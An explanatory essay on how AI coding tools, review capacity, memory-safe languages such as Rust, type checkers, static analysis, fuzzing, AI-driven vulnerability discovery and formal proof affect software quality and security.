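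Productivity gains from early AI coding assistants were smaller for whole projects than for single tasks. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the research. Small experiments found gains of 21 to 56 percent, and field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and Cisco found similar ones. But a study based on Copilot's own usage data found that projects accepted only 6.5 percent more pull requests. Experiments on whether assistants made people's code more or less secure had mixed results.

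In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers did tasks from their daily work. According to He and colleagues, AI tools from early 2025, including the code editor Cursor, did not make these developers faster. Possible reasons included unreliable AI, complex tasks and developers' excessive optimism about how much the tools would help. The trial is a reason to be wary of developers' own estimates of time saved, but it is much weaker evidence about tools from late 2026 or people working on unfamiliar code.

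He et al. studied how adopting Cursor affected whole projects. Developers can add a file of instructions for Cursor to a project, and the date of that file gives a rough adoption date. The researchers matched 806 GitHub projects that first added such a file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not added one. They then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters over the same months. This cancels out trends that affect both groups equally, such as a general rise in activity on GitHub.

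In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as the researchers would have expected without adoption. The gain disappeared after two months. Across all the months after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 29 percent, with a 95 percent range from 4 to 58 percent. The number of commits, which are saved sets of edits, rose by 3 percent, which was not statistically significant.

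The effects on the code lasted longer than the burst of output. Warnings from static analysis, in which a program inspects code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30 percent. A measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42 percent. Both estimates adjust for the size of the project, so the increases aren't only due to there being more code. Further analysis suggested that the added warnings and complexity slowed later work, which would help explain why the burst didn't last.

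These results are worrying, but they don't show that the software failed more often. The study did not count defects or failures, and many static analysis warnings are false alarms. Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, so a company with dedicated testers might see different results. The comparison projects may also have been using other AI tools. The researchers did not know which models developers had chosen. Their data ended in August 2025, and they expected the results might change as the tools matured.

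By 2026 some companies were reporting larger and more lasting gains. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify now merges more than twice as many changes a month as before. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises data on 28 million automated runs from CircleCI, a continuous integration vendor. In that data, average throughput rose 59 percent in a year, but nearly all of the gain went to the top 5 percent of teams.

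The CircleCI summary also states that AI-generated code breaks more often and takes longer to fix. If this refers to failed runs, the automatic checks caught these problems, and the number that reached users could have risen or fallen.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. Developers may have become more realistic or forgotten how long the work used to take, since the tools probably didn't get worse. The survey also found that engineering leaders spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, so some of the time saved writing code may become work for someone else.

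### Failures after release

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams for several years about throughput, roughly how quickly and often changes reach users, and stability, which falls when those changes cause failures or need urgent repairs. According to *AI Impact Brief*, every 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent lower stability in DORA's 2024 data. Most assistants then still suggested lines of code or answered questions in a chat window.

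In DORA's 2025 report, which drew on nearly 5,000 responses, the throughput result reversed but the stability result did not. Harvey (2025) wrote in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability in organisations without solid foundations. Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget that this was unsurprising because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

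If he is right, the loss of stability may be temporary. But these are correlations in survey answers, and pressure on a team might lead it both to adopt AI and to release software too hastily. Still, two consecutive reports found a correlation in the same direction, which is better evidence about failures than anything in the Cursor study.

DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), in DORA's model the change failure rate (the share of releases that cause a failure) rises from 5 to 6 percent after AI adoption. If a team also goes from 100 releases a month to 200, its failures rise from 5 to 12 a month.

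The same post gives much more alarming numbers, in which incidents rose 242 percent per pull request and nearly 60 percent per month. Both figures can describe the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, but the post says that teams completed more work. The figures may come from different groups or ways of averaging. Until someone reconciles them, they are a poor basis for estimating how much harm AI-written code does.

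DORA's 2026 report also describes productivity falling for one to three months after adoption and then rising, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). He and colleagues found the opposite, a burst of output that faded after two months. Both patterns could be real, because a small open-source project can start generating code on the first day, whereas a large company has to train people and change its procedures. Judging either kind of team by its first three months would be risky.

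### When faster changes fail less often

A team can deliver more often and have a lower failure rate if it makes each release smaller. Suppose that it has 100 changes to release, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a failure:

| Release plan | Chance that a given release fails | Changes to suspect if it does |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 100 together | 87% | 100 |
| Ten releases of 10 | 18% | 10 |
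| One at a time | 2% | 1 |

The change failure rate falls from 87 to 2 percent, but the team has prevented no defects, because on average two of the 100 changes are faulty whichever plan it chooses. Small releases let engineers find a faulty change sooner and remove it without also withdrawing the other 99, so users spend less time with the failure. They also make it less likely that two new faults appear together and combine, which was Holzmann's worry about spacecraft.

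AI can push teams towards larger changes by making them easy to produce. *AI Impact Brief* attributes the fall in stability in DORA's 2024 data to larger changes, not to bad code as such. He and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this. If lines added rose by 29 percent and commits by only 3 percent, the average commit grew by about a quarter. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, summarises DORA's 2025 advice, which includes working in small batches, committing often and making changes easy to undo.

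Good tests matter more as the number of changes grows, because a company can run the same tests on twice as many changes by paying for twice as much computing time, but a reviewer can't read twice as fast. However, an agent may copy a project's weaknesses along with its style. On DevOps Paradox, Viktor Farcic gives the example of flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when the code is fine. An agent that finds flaky tests in a project will write more of them, and developers who are used to false alarms may then ignore a real failure.

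Review is the hardest part to speed up. Suppose reviewers can handle an average of 50 changes a week, and both the arrivals and the time each review takes vary randomly. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to completed review is 1/(50 − weekly arrivals) weeks. With 40 changes a week, that is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. With 48, it is half a week, so a 20 percent increase in submissions makes the average five times as long. With more than 50, the queue keeps growing.

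Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes a possible bottleneck of this kind. Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, found that developers using AI completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, but their companies delivered no faster overall. So pull requests per task rose by about 64 percent. Some teams may have split their work into smaller pieces, which would be good, and others may have needed more attempts to get it right. Either way, reviewers had more pull requests to review for each finished task.

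A team whose reviewers cannot keep up has to let the queue grow, find more reviewers or review less carefully. Suppose one change in ten still has a defect after the automatic tests, and reviewers catch 60 percent of those defects. With 40 changes a week, 4 defects reach review and 1.6 get past it. Suppose AI then doubles the number of changes to 80. If the reviewers read 50 and approve the other 30 unread, they miss 2 defects in the changes they read and let through 3 in the changes they don't. Output doubles, but the defects that reach users more than triple, from 1.6 to 5 a week.

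Better tests can compensate only if they are much better. If they halve the number of defects that reach review, 2.5 a week still get through, which is fewer per change than before AI but more in total. To bring the total back to 1.6 a week, the tests would have to catch about two thirds of the defects that would otherwise reach review. Android's figures on reviews and rollbacks suggest that the scrutiny each change needs also depends on the programming language.

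In *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) treats code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to move beyond. How safe this is depends on what replaces it. After its monthly changes more than doubled, Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks, in which engineers withdraw a faulty change and restore the earlier version. A rollback limits how long a defect does harm, so a music service can tolerate more defects getting past its reviewers if it notices them quickly. On an aircraft in flight, a rollback after the first failure may come too late to help.

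## Programming languages that rule out errors

A programming language can reduce reviewers' work, because its compiler can reject certain errors before anyone else sees the code. The best-documented example is memory safety. In C and C++, the traditional languages for operating systems, programmers reserve and release memory themselves, and a mistake can let an attacker take over the program. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, has rules that let its compiler catch most of these mistakes. Google writes much of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in Rust, and has published figures on security and speed.

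### Using memory after releasing it

These four lines of C reserve 16 bytes of memory, store a name there, release the memory and then read it anyway:

```c
char *name = malloc(16);
strcpy(name, "Alice");
free(name);
printf("%s", name);
```

C compilers accept this, though some print a warning. The mistake is obvious here, but in a large program the release and the later use can be in different files, written by different people. In between, the program may reuse the same bytes for something else, such as an incoming message. Suppose the bytes originally held the location of the code that runs when the user closes a window. An attacker can send a message that puts a different location there, and when the user closes the window, the program jumps to that location instead. Real attacks usually take more steps, because modern systems have defences, but they work on this principle.

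Google (2022) explains that a defect that bypasses a permission check usually exposes only particular data or functions. But an attacker who can run code inside a program has access to everything the program can reach, including ways to attack other programs.

The equivalent Rust program does not compile:

```rust
let name = String::from("Alice");
drop(name);
println!("{}", name);   // error: borrow of moved value
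```

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. If a program hands a string to a function that releases it, the original variable no longer owns the string, so the compiler rejects any later code that tries to read that variable. Other parts of a program can borrow a value without owning it, but the compiler rejects any borrowing that might outlast the value. It also lets either several parts read a value or one part change it, but not both at once.

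The compiler applies these rules before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. Some errors have to be checked for while the program runs. If a program tries to read the tenth item in a list of five, Rust stops it, which is usually better than letting an attacker take control of it. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which permits operations the compiler cannot verify, such as controlling hardware directly.

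### Android's vulnerabilities since 2019

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. The table combines Google's 2022 figures with figures from Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The last column is an estimate based on the other two.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
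|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | no count given | below 20% | – |

Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by 84 percent in five years, but the total only halved because other kinds became more common. The memory-safety share can also fall because people are finding more of the other kinds, so the 2025 share is hard to interpret without a count.

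The harm from Android's vulnerabilities probably fell by more than their number did. In 2022, memory-safety errors made up 36 percent of all Android vulnerabilities, but 86 percent of those rated most severe and 89 percent of those attackers could exploit remotely.

More recent totals vary too much to tell whether the trend has continued. Google fixed 25 Android vulnerabilities of all kinds in October 2026 (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Memory errors remain. A December release fixed two that could let a remote attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user (RodHat, *Android 17 QPR2*, 2026).

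### Why changing only new code works

Google left most of Android's existing C and C++ in place and concentrated on writing new code in safer languages. This works because people gradually find and fix the vulnerabilities in old code, so most of those that remain are in recent changes. In Android and Google's Chromium browser project, a vulnerability lasts about 2.5 years on average. If repairs follow an exponential curve, the density of vulnerabilities in untouched code after t years is e^(−t/2.5) times the original, so new code has about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Lifetimes from a broader study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4.

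Suppose a team's new C++ code adds 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities a year, and each lasts 2.5 years on average. The program settles at about 250 vulnerabilities, with the team repairing 100 a year. If the team then writes all its new code in Rust and adds no more vulnerabilities, about 92 will remain after 2.5 years and 34 after five. Rewriting all the code that was more than five years old at the time of the switch would have removed only 34 of the original 250, at far greater expense.

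Software teams change languages slowly. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years while its developers take ten years to switch languages. In the simulation, vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

However, these lifetimes cover only known vulnerabilities. The 15- and 20-year-old defects that Mozilla recently found in Firefox show how long some can survive. If AI detectors find many more like them, old code will turn out to be less safe than the exponential curve implies, and switching languages will reduce the total number of vulnerabilities more slowly.

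### One near-miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, reports that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++. Google has found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. That is a ratio of 5,000, so "more than 1,000" is a cautious summary. One case is a small sample, but even if the expected number of vulnerabilities were 5.6, the top of the 95 percent range, the ratio would still be about 900.

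The one case, CVE-2025-48530, was in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images, and had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). The code could write past the end of its memory. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks with pages that no program may access, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting other data. Google fixed the defect before any public release, but the response was slower because the crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause.

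The figure for C and C++ is less reliable than the one for Rust. Google gave a similar density in 2022, but only for "many" components, such as media and Bluetooth, which may be worse than average. At that rate, five million lines would contain 5,000 vulnerabilities, 22 times as many as Google reported for all of Android in 2019. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its defects. But even if typical C++ has a tenth of the historical density, and half of the Rust vulnerabilities are still undiscovered, C++ would have 250 times as many vulnerabilities per line as Rust.

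Unsafe Rust has also been safer than its name suggests. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the historical C and C++ rate, those lines alone would contain 200 vulnerabilities.

### Faster reviews and fewer rollbacks

Rust changes on Android need about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend 25 percent less time in review. For medium and large changes, Rust's rollback rate is about a quarter of the C++ rate. A year earlier, Google had reported a Rust rollback rate less than half that of C++.

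Preventing a class of error can improve both safety and speed because errors found late take more work to fix. The author sees a compiler error almost immediately, before anyone reviews the change. After a rollback, engineers have to rewrite the change, review it again and sometimes rebuild a release, while other teams wait. Safer code can also run without some protective layers. Google rewrote Chromium's QR code generator in Rust and then removed its sandbox, a barrier that isolates risky code, and the generator became 20 times faster.

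On these figures, Rust has improved safety more than speed. If we measure safety as changes per rollback, Rust improves it fourfold, a gain of ln 4, or 1.39. Cutting review time by 25 percent would raise output by at most a third if review were a developer's only work, which is a gain of 0.29. The difference between the two gains, D, is then 1.10. If review takes a fifth of a developer's time, the output gain from faster reviews is 0.05, though avoiding rollbacks would add to it.

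### Whether the easy components moved first

Google is reporting on its own decision to adopt Rust. The vulnerability counts are fairly easy to trust, because they come from public bulletins and include vulnerabilities that outsiders reported for rewards. The review and rollback figures come from internal records. Vander Stoep's charts show relative rates without units, so outsiders cannot tell how common rollbacks are in either language.

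A more serious objection is that teams may have chosen Rust for new, self-contained components and left the oldest and most tangled ones in C++. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom write in both languages, so larger changes or weaker programmers are less likely to explain the difference. But adding 100 lines to a new component may still be easier than editing 100 lines of an old one.

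The trend over time is a better answer to the concern that the easy components moved to Rust first. If they had, Rust's advantage should have shrunk as harder ones followed. But Rust's rollback rate was still falling in 2025, when Rust overtook C++ in net new code. The early Rust components also included encryption key storage and a new radio system, neither of which is obviously easy.

The fall in vulnerabilities across the whole platform is also evidence that the change of language worked, because just moving easy components to another language would not reduce Android's total. Google also improved its memory allocators and its fuzzing, which tests programs with huge numbers of generated inputs, but it notes that other projects with these tools did not see a similar drop.

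However, Rust cannot have caused most of that fall. About three quarters of the decline from 223 to 36 had happened by 2022, when Rust made up only 21 percent of new code in Android's low-level languages. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, presumably caused much of the early decline. The platform-wide trend is therefore good evidence for memory-safe languages in general, but weaker evidence for Rust in particular.

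### What type checkers catch

A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where a program needs a number. JavaScript, the main language of web pages, will add the number 3 to the text "0" and produce "30". If the programmer labels both inputs as numbers, a checker such as Microsoft's TypeScript or Facebook's Flow reports the error before the program runs.

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, measured how many real bugs the type checkers TypeScript and Flow could have caught. They sampled 400 fixed bugs from 398 JavaScript projects on GitHub, restored the code from just before each fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines, and ran both checkers. Each caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.5 to 18.5 percent.

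Testing two versions of a checker on the same bugs also avoids the detection trap. TypeScript 1.8 could catch 38 of the bugs. Version 2.0, which added stricter checks for missing values, could catch 22 more.

The 15 percent figure probably understates what a type checker prevents, because Gao and colleagues studied only bugs that developers had already added to a shared project. Programmers who use a checker also fix many errors before anyone else sees them. However, the researchers knew where each bug was, while an ordinary team would have to label its whole program. A Microsoft manager told them that preventing even 10 percent of such bugs would be "a no-brainer" unless it doubled development time. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) interprets the same result less favourably, describing neither checker as particularly effective. A 15 percent reduction has a modest effect on the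 total number of bugs, since a team that writes 18 percent more code cancels it out.

### The dispute over languages on GitHub

In *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (2017), Ray, Posnett and colleagues compared 17 languages across 728 projects. They counted commits whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix", and adjusted for each project's age, size, number of commits and number of developers. They estimated that C++ had about 55 percent more bug-fixing commits than Haskell, a language with strict types. But language accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation their model explained, and they warned that even this small effect might reflect the kind of people who choose each language.

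In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) found serious problems in the data. Some files counted as TypeScript were translations of text, dated before TypeScript existed. Ten professional developers checked a sample of 400 commits and judged that 36 percent of those labeled as bug fixes were not. One had been labeled a bug fix because "infix" contains "fix". After corrections, only four of the original 11 languages still had a statistically significant association with bugs, and the gap between C++ and Haskell fell to about 32 percent. A gap that size would matter if the language caused it, but projects varied so much that the ranges for the best and worst languages overlapped substantially.

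Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) argued in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* that the reanalysis had largely reproduced their findings and had used too strict a correction for testing many languages at once. Both sides agree that the effects are small and may not exist.

This does not contradict Android's results. Ray and colleagues classified only about 5 percent of the bugs as memory errors, and Berger and colleagues found fewer than half as many when they tried to reconstruct the categories. A language that eliminated every memory error could prevent most of the worst attacks and still reduce the total number of bugs by at most about 5 percent, which would be hard to see in such noisy data.

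The same figure casts some doubt on how much memory safety contributed to the fall in Android's rollbacks. If memory errors caused 5 percent of rollbacks, eliminating them could not reduce rollbacks by 75 percent. Memory errors may well cause a larger share in an operating system, and Rust has other checks, such as making programmers deal with missing values. But part of the difference could also be because Rust was used for easier components, so the rollback rate is weaker evidence for Rust than the vulnerability counts are.

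### Wrong requirements and faulty logic

A compiler can check whether a program follows the rules of its language, but not whether it does what the programmer intended. Berger and colleagues give the example of a programmer who connects to the wrong network port. A type checker would accept the program because the port number is a valid number. Of the bugs that neither checker in Gao and colleagues' study could catch, 78 percent were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do. On Android, most of the vulnerabilities in Java code are logic errors, such as letting an app bypass a permission.

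Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026), in *From Logic to Toolchains*, examined 633 bugs in 16 TypeScript projects. Of these, 172 were problems with build tools and settings, 88 were incorrect uses of other software, 75 were type errors, 59 were logic errors and only four were crashes while the program was running. TypeScript lets some type errors through because programmers can label a value as "any" type and avoid the check. They conclude that static types reduced the older kinds of error and moved the fragility into the tools. The reduction is plausible, but the study measured the mix of bugs rather than the number per line of code. Two of the 16 projects also account for 72 of the 172 tool problems.

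Programmers can turn some logic errors into type errors by giving the compiler more information. If a program stores metres and feet as different types, the compiler will reject code that adds them. It will still accept a program that consistently uses the wrong height, such as one that correctly implements a mistake in an aircraft's written requirements.

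## Static analysis, fuzzing and formal proof

A compiler rejects programs that break the rules of their language. Engineers can use static analysis, fuzzing or formal proof to catch errors that those rules allow. Static analysis examines code without running it, fuzzing runs code on generated inputs, and formal proof shows that code meets a written specification.

| | Static analysis | Fuzzing | Formal proof |
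|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Source code and rules to check | A program that runs and some sample data | Code and a specification |
| Steps | Trace possible paths through the code | Change the data, run the program, keep data that reaches new code | Show by logic that every possible run meets the specification |
| Output | Warnings | Data that makes the program fail | A proof that a computer can check |
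| Failure mode | False alarms and missed defects | Defects that the data never triggers | A wrong specification or a false assumption |

Fuzzing, and static analysis as most companies use it, only search for defects, so they cannot show that none remain. A proof can rule out whole classes of defects, but it usually takes far more work.

### How an analyser follows a value

Suppose a shop's program has a function that looks up a customer and returns nothing if there is no such customer. Another function, in a different file, prints the customer's address without checking whether the lookup succeeded. The program works until somebody types an unknown name, and then it crashes. A static analyser can find this defect in four steps:

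1. It reads the lookup function and stores a short summary, such as "may return nothing".
2. It reads every function that calls the lookup, using the summary instead of reading the lookup again.
3. It traces the paths from each call and finds one on which the program uses the result without a check.
4. It gives the programmer a warning that lists the steps on that path.

The summaries make this fast enough for very large programs because the analyser reads each function only a few times. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that Zoncolan, the company's security analyser, can process more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes. Another Facebook analyser, Infer, found a defect like the one above in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and reported it in a warning with 61 steps.

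A false alarm occurs when the analyser reports a path that the program can never take. In the shop example, an earlier screen might accept only the names of existing customers. Designers can make the analyser suppress doubtful warnings, but it then misses more real defects. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe how Coverity, which began selling an analyser in 2002, typically chose to miss some defects in order to reduce false alarms.

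### Warnings that programmers ignore

Coverity made that choice because customers tended to ignore the tool, including its true warnings, once more than about 30 percent of the warnings were false. It aimed to keep false warnings below 20 percent. But customers also dismissed true warnings that they didn't understand. One programmer insisted that the C standard lets a program write one place past the end of an array, which it does not. For many years Coverity left out checks for errors between parallel threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) because these errors were too difficult to explain to many users, though not too difficult to find.

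Programmers often leave even genuine defects alone, depending on when they see the warning:

| Where developers saw the warnings | Share fixed |
|---|---:|
| Google, company-wide clean-up week in 2009 | 16% |
| Facebook, list from a nightly run of Infer | almost 0% |
| Facebook, Infer's comments during code review | over 70% |
| Facebook, warnings about parallel threads | about 50% |

Facebook first ran Infer every night on its whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the warnings to developers, who fixed almost none of them. It then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the warnings in the code review. The false alarm rate was the same, but developers now fixed more than 70 percent of the warnings.

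The developers explained that a warning about old code forced them to stop their current work and remember how that code worked, whereas a warning during review was about code they already had in mind. The nightly list also often reached the wrong person, since whoever wrote the code might have left the company.

Older warnings probably matter less, too. The nightly list covered the whole app, while the review comments covered only new problems, so the warnings differed in age as well as timing. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey of developers about problems that the company's analysers had found. The developers considered 74 percent of those flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21 percent of those found in code that Google had already accepted. Testers and reviewers had probably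 already caught many of the serious problems in the accepted code.

Google had tried a nightly list of warnings in 2006, but few engineers looked at it. In the clean-up week of 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. Many of the others were real bugs but not important enough to fix. Similarly, Coverity customers with more than about 1,000 existing warnings usually set them aside and fixed only new ones. This can be sensible, because repairing code that nobody has touched for years may introduce a new defect, and many old defects almost never cause a failure.

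Google later turned its most reliable checks into compiler errors, after fixing every existing case in its own code. It showed warnings from less certain checks during code review, through its Tricorder system. Google counts a warning as an effective false alarm if the developer takes no action, even if the defect is real, and it required each Tricorder check to keep its rate of effective false alarms below 10 percent. In January 2018, reviewers asked authors to fix more than 5,000 findings a day, and people marked 250 a day as not useful.

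A better analyser can look like a setback to a manager. One Coverity customer had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when it installed a new version that reported 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work. This is the detection trap again. A manager whose bonus depends on a falling error count has a reason to keep the weaker tool.

Facebook's figures for its analyser Zoncolan are better evidence of how many failures the company avoided than the number of warnings fixed. Zoncolan detected 43.3 percent of severe security bugs, more than manual security reviews or reports from outsiders. In six months it caught 211 severe problems in proposed changes and 122 in existing code. Reviewers might have found some of these anyway, so the number of severe bugs that reached users probably fell by less than 43 percent.

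### How fuzzing finds a crash

A fuzzer needs a program it can run and a harness, a small piece of code that passes data to the part under test. It starts with a few valid inputs, such as small image files, changes some of their bytes and runs the program on the result. If a changed file makes the program execute code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file so a developer can reproduce the failure.

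A fuzzer needs far fewer tries if it keeps inputs that partly succeed. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. Random data passes this check about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can detect when the first byte is right, because the program goes on to the next comparison. The fuzzer therefore needs about 256 tries for each byte, or roughly 1,000 in total.

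Google's OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers for open-source projects for free. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reports that in its first five months the service found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities, while processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. The latest totals on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, from May 2025, are more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. The average rose from about 21 bugs per project after five months to only about 50 after more than eight years. This could mean that a fuzzer quickly finds most of the defects it can detect, though many projects joined later and had less time to accumulate bugs.

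Fuzzing gives very few false alarms, because every crash is a real failure of the tested code unless the harness is at fault. Its main weakness is that it misses defects its inputs never trigger. In 2024 Google found an OpenSSL defect that had probably existed for two decades. An AI model had written the harness that exposed it, and Google said existing harnesses written by people could not have exposed it (The Hacker News (2024)). Fuzzing can miss defects even when it runs every line, because a line can be safe with one value and unsafe with another.

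Harnesses can have defects of their own. *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, from the fuzzing project FuzzingBrain, describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 proposed repairs. The audit also exposed two defects in the tested software, including a 25-year-old error in OpenSSL.

### The same crash for attackers and defenders

A maintainer can use a crashing input to repair a program, and an attacker can use the same input to start building an exploit, a working attack that uses the defect. Defenders have an advantage because they can test code before releasing it, and attackers often can't see the source code of commercial products. But an attacker may need only one dangerous defect that the defenders haven't repaired.

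Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and attackers have an independent 10 percent chance of finding each one that remains. If defenders repair 90, the attackers still have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If defenders repair 99, the chance falls to 10 percent. So the next nine repairs can matter more to users than the first 90.

Attackers and defenders who use the same tool will often find the same defects. This helps defenders who search first and repair what they find, but it helps attackers when the repairs are late or users don't install them.

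### Who gains first from AI

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Mozilla used on Firefox. The project aimed to repair important software before attackers had equally capable models, the order that Bostrom recommended. By late May, Anthropic and its partners reported finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company then extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

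Patches, the updates that repair vulnerabilities, have come much more slowly. The table covers open-source projects that Anthropic notified. It combines May figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, with November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
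| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported vulnerabilities with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, because reports arrived six to seven times as fast as patches. Some of the reports were recent, and some may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. The Next Web, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, compared the 97 patches with all 10,000 findings, which makes the delay look worse than it was, because Anthropic had reported only 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers by then.

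In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) said of the early figures that there was "something fishy about the data", and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The company has since published coded records of 7,349 findings, so that when it releases the details, outsiders can check them against the records. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. These were only a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to severe ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

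Human review and repair are now the main limit. Anthropic has to wait for human reviewers before it can report many of its findings, and maintainers have to understand each report, write a fix and release it. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that maintainers are overwhelmed and that many AI-written patches aren't worth the time it takes to review them. Their solution is for OSS-Fuzz to attach an AI-written patch to its reports after testing that the patch stops the crash and breaks nothing else. For now, Google's engineers also review each patch before a maintainer sees it.

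Attackers have similar tools. In May 2026 Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them, and the software's maker has released a patch. Secrecy also gives less protection than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a vulnerability before the public patch, when he knew only roughly what it concerned.

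These cases don't show how often attackers beat defenders to a vulnerability. The Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google* that vulnerabilities found with AI were also more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. That could be because AI is good at finding such vulnerabilities or because people direct it at the most exposed software.

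Patching too fast can also break systems. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, note that vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Outages followed within days at organisations including Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, suggesting that rushed patches were causing failures.

Defenders probably gained first where they had early access and could update their users quickly, as Mozilla could. Projects run by a few volunteers, and devices whose owners rarely install updates, may be worse off for a while. In the longer run, defenders should benefit more if they search new code for defects before releasing it and fix old defects faster than attackers can exploit them. The patching figures so far show that much of this work remains.

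### What a proof covers

For a formal proof, engineers write a specification in precise logic and show that the code satisfies it for every permitted input. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. Testing can't cover that many cases. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to check them all.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what people wanted. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The engineers also have to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

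Intel learned the limits of testing in 1994, when customers found that its Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some rare divisions. Five entries were missing from a table in the chip, and the company set aside $475 million, mostly to replace processors. It then used formal verification much more. In 2009 Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues described how Intel had made it the main check on the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out instructions. The work took about 20 person-years, and Intel dropped its usual testing for that part, which measured how much of the design the tests had covered.

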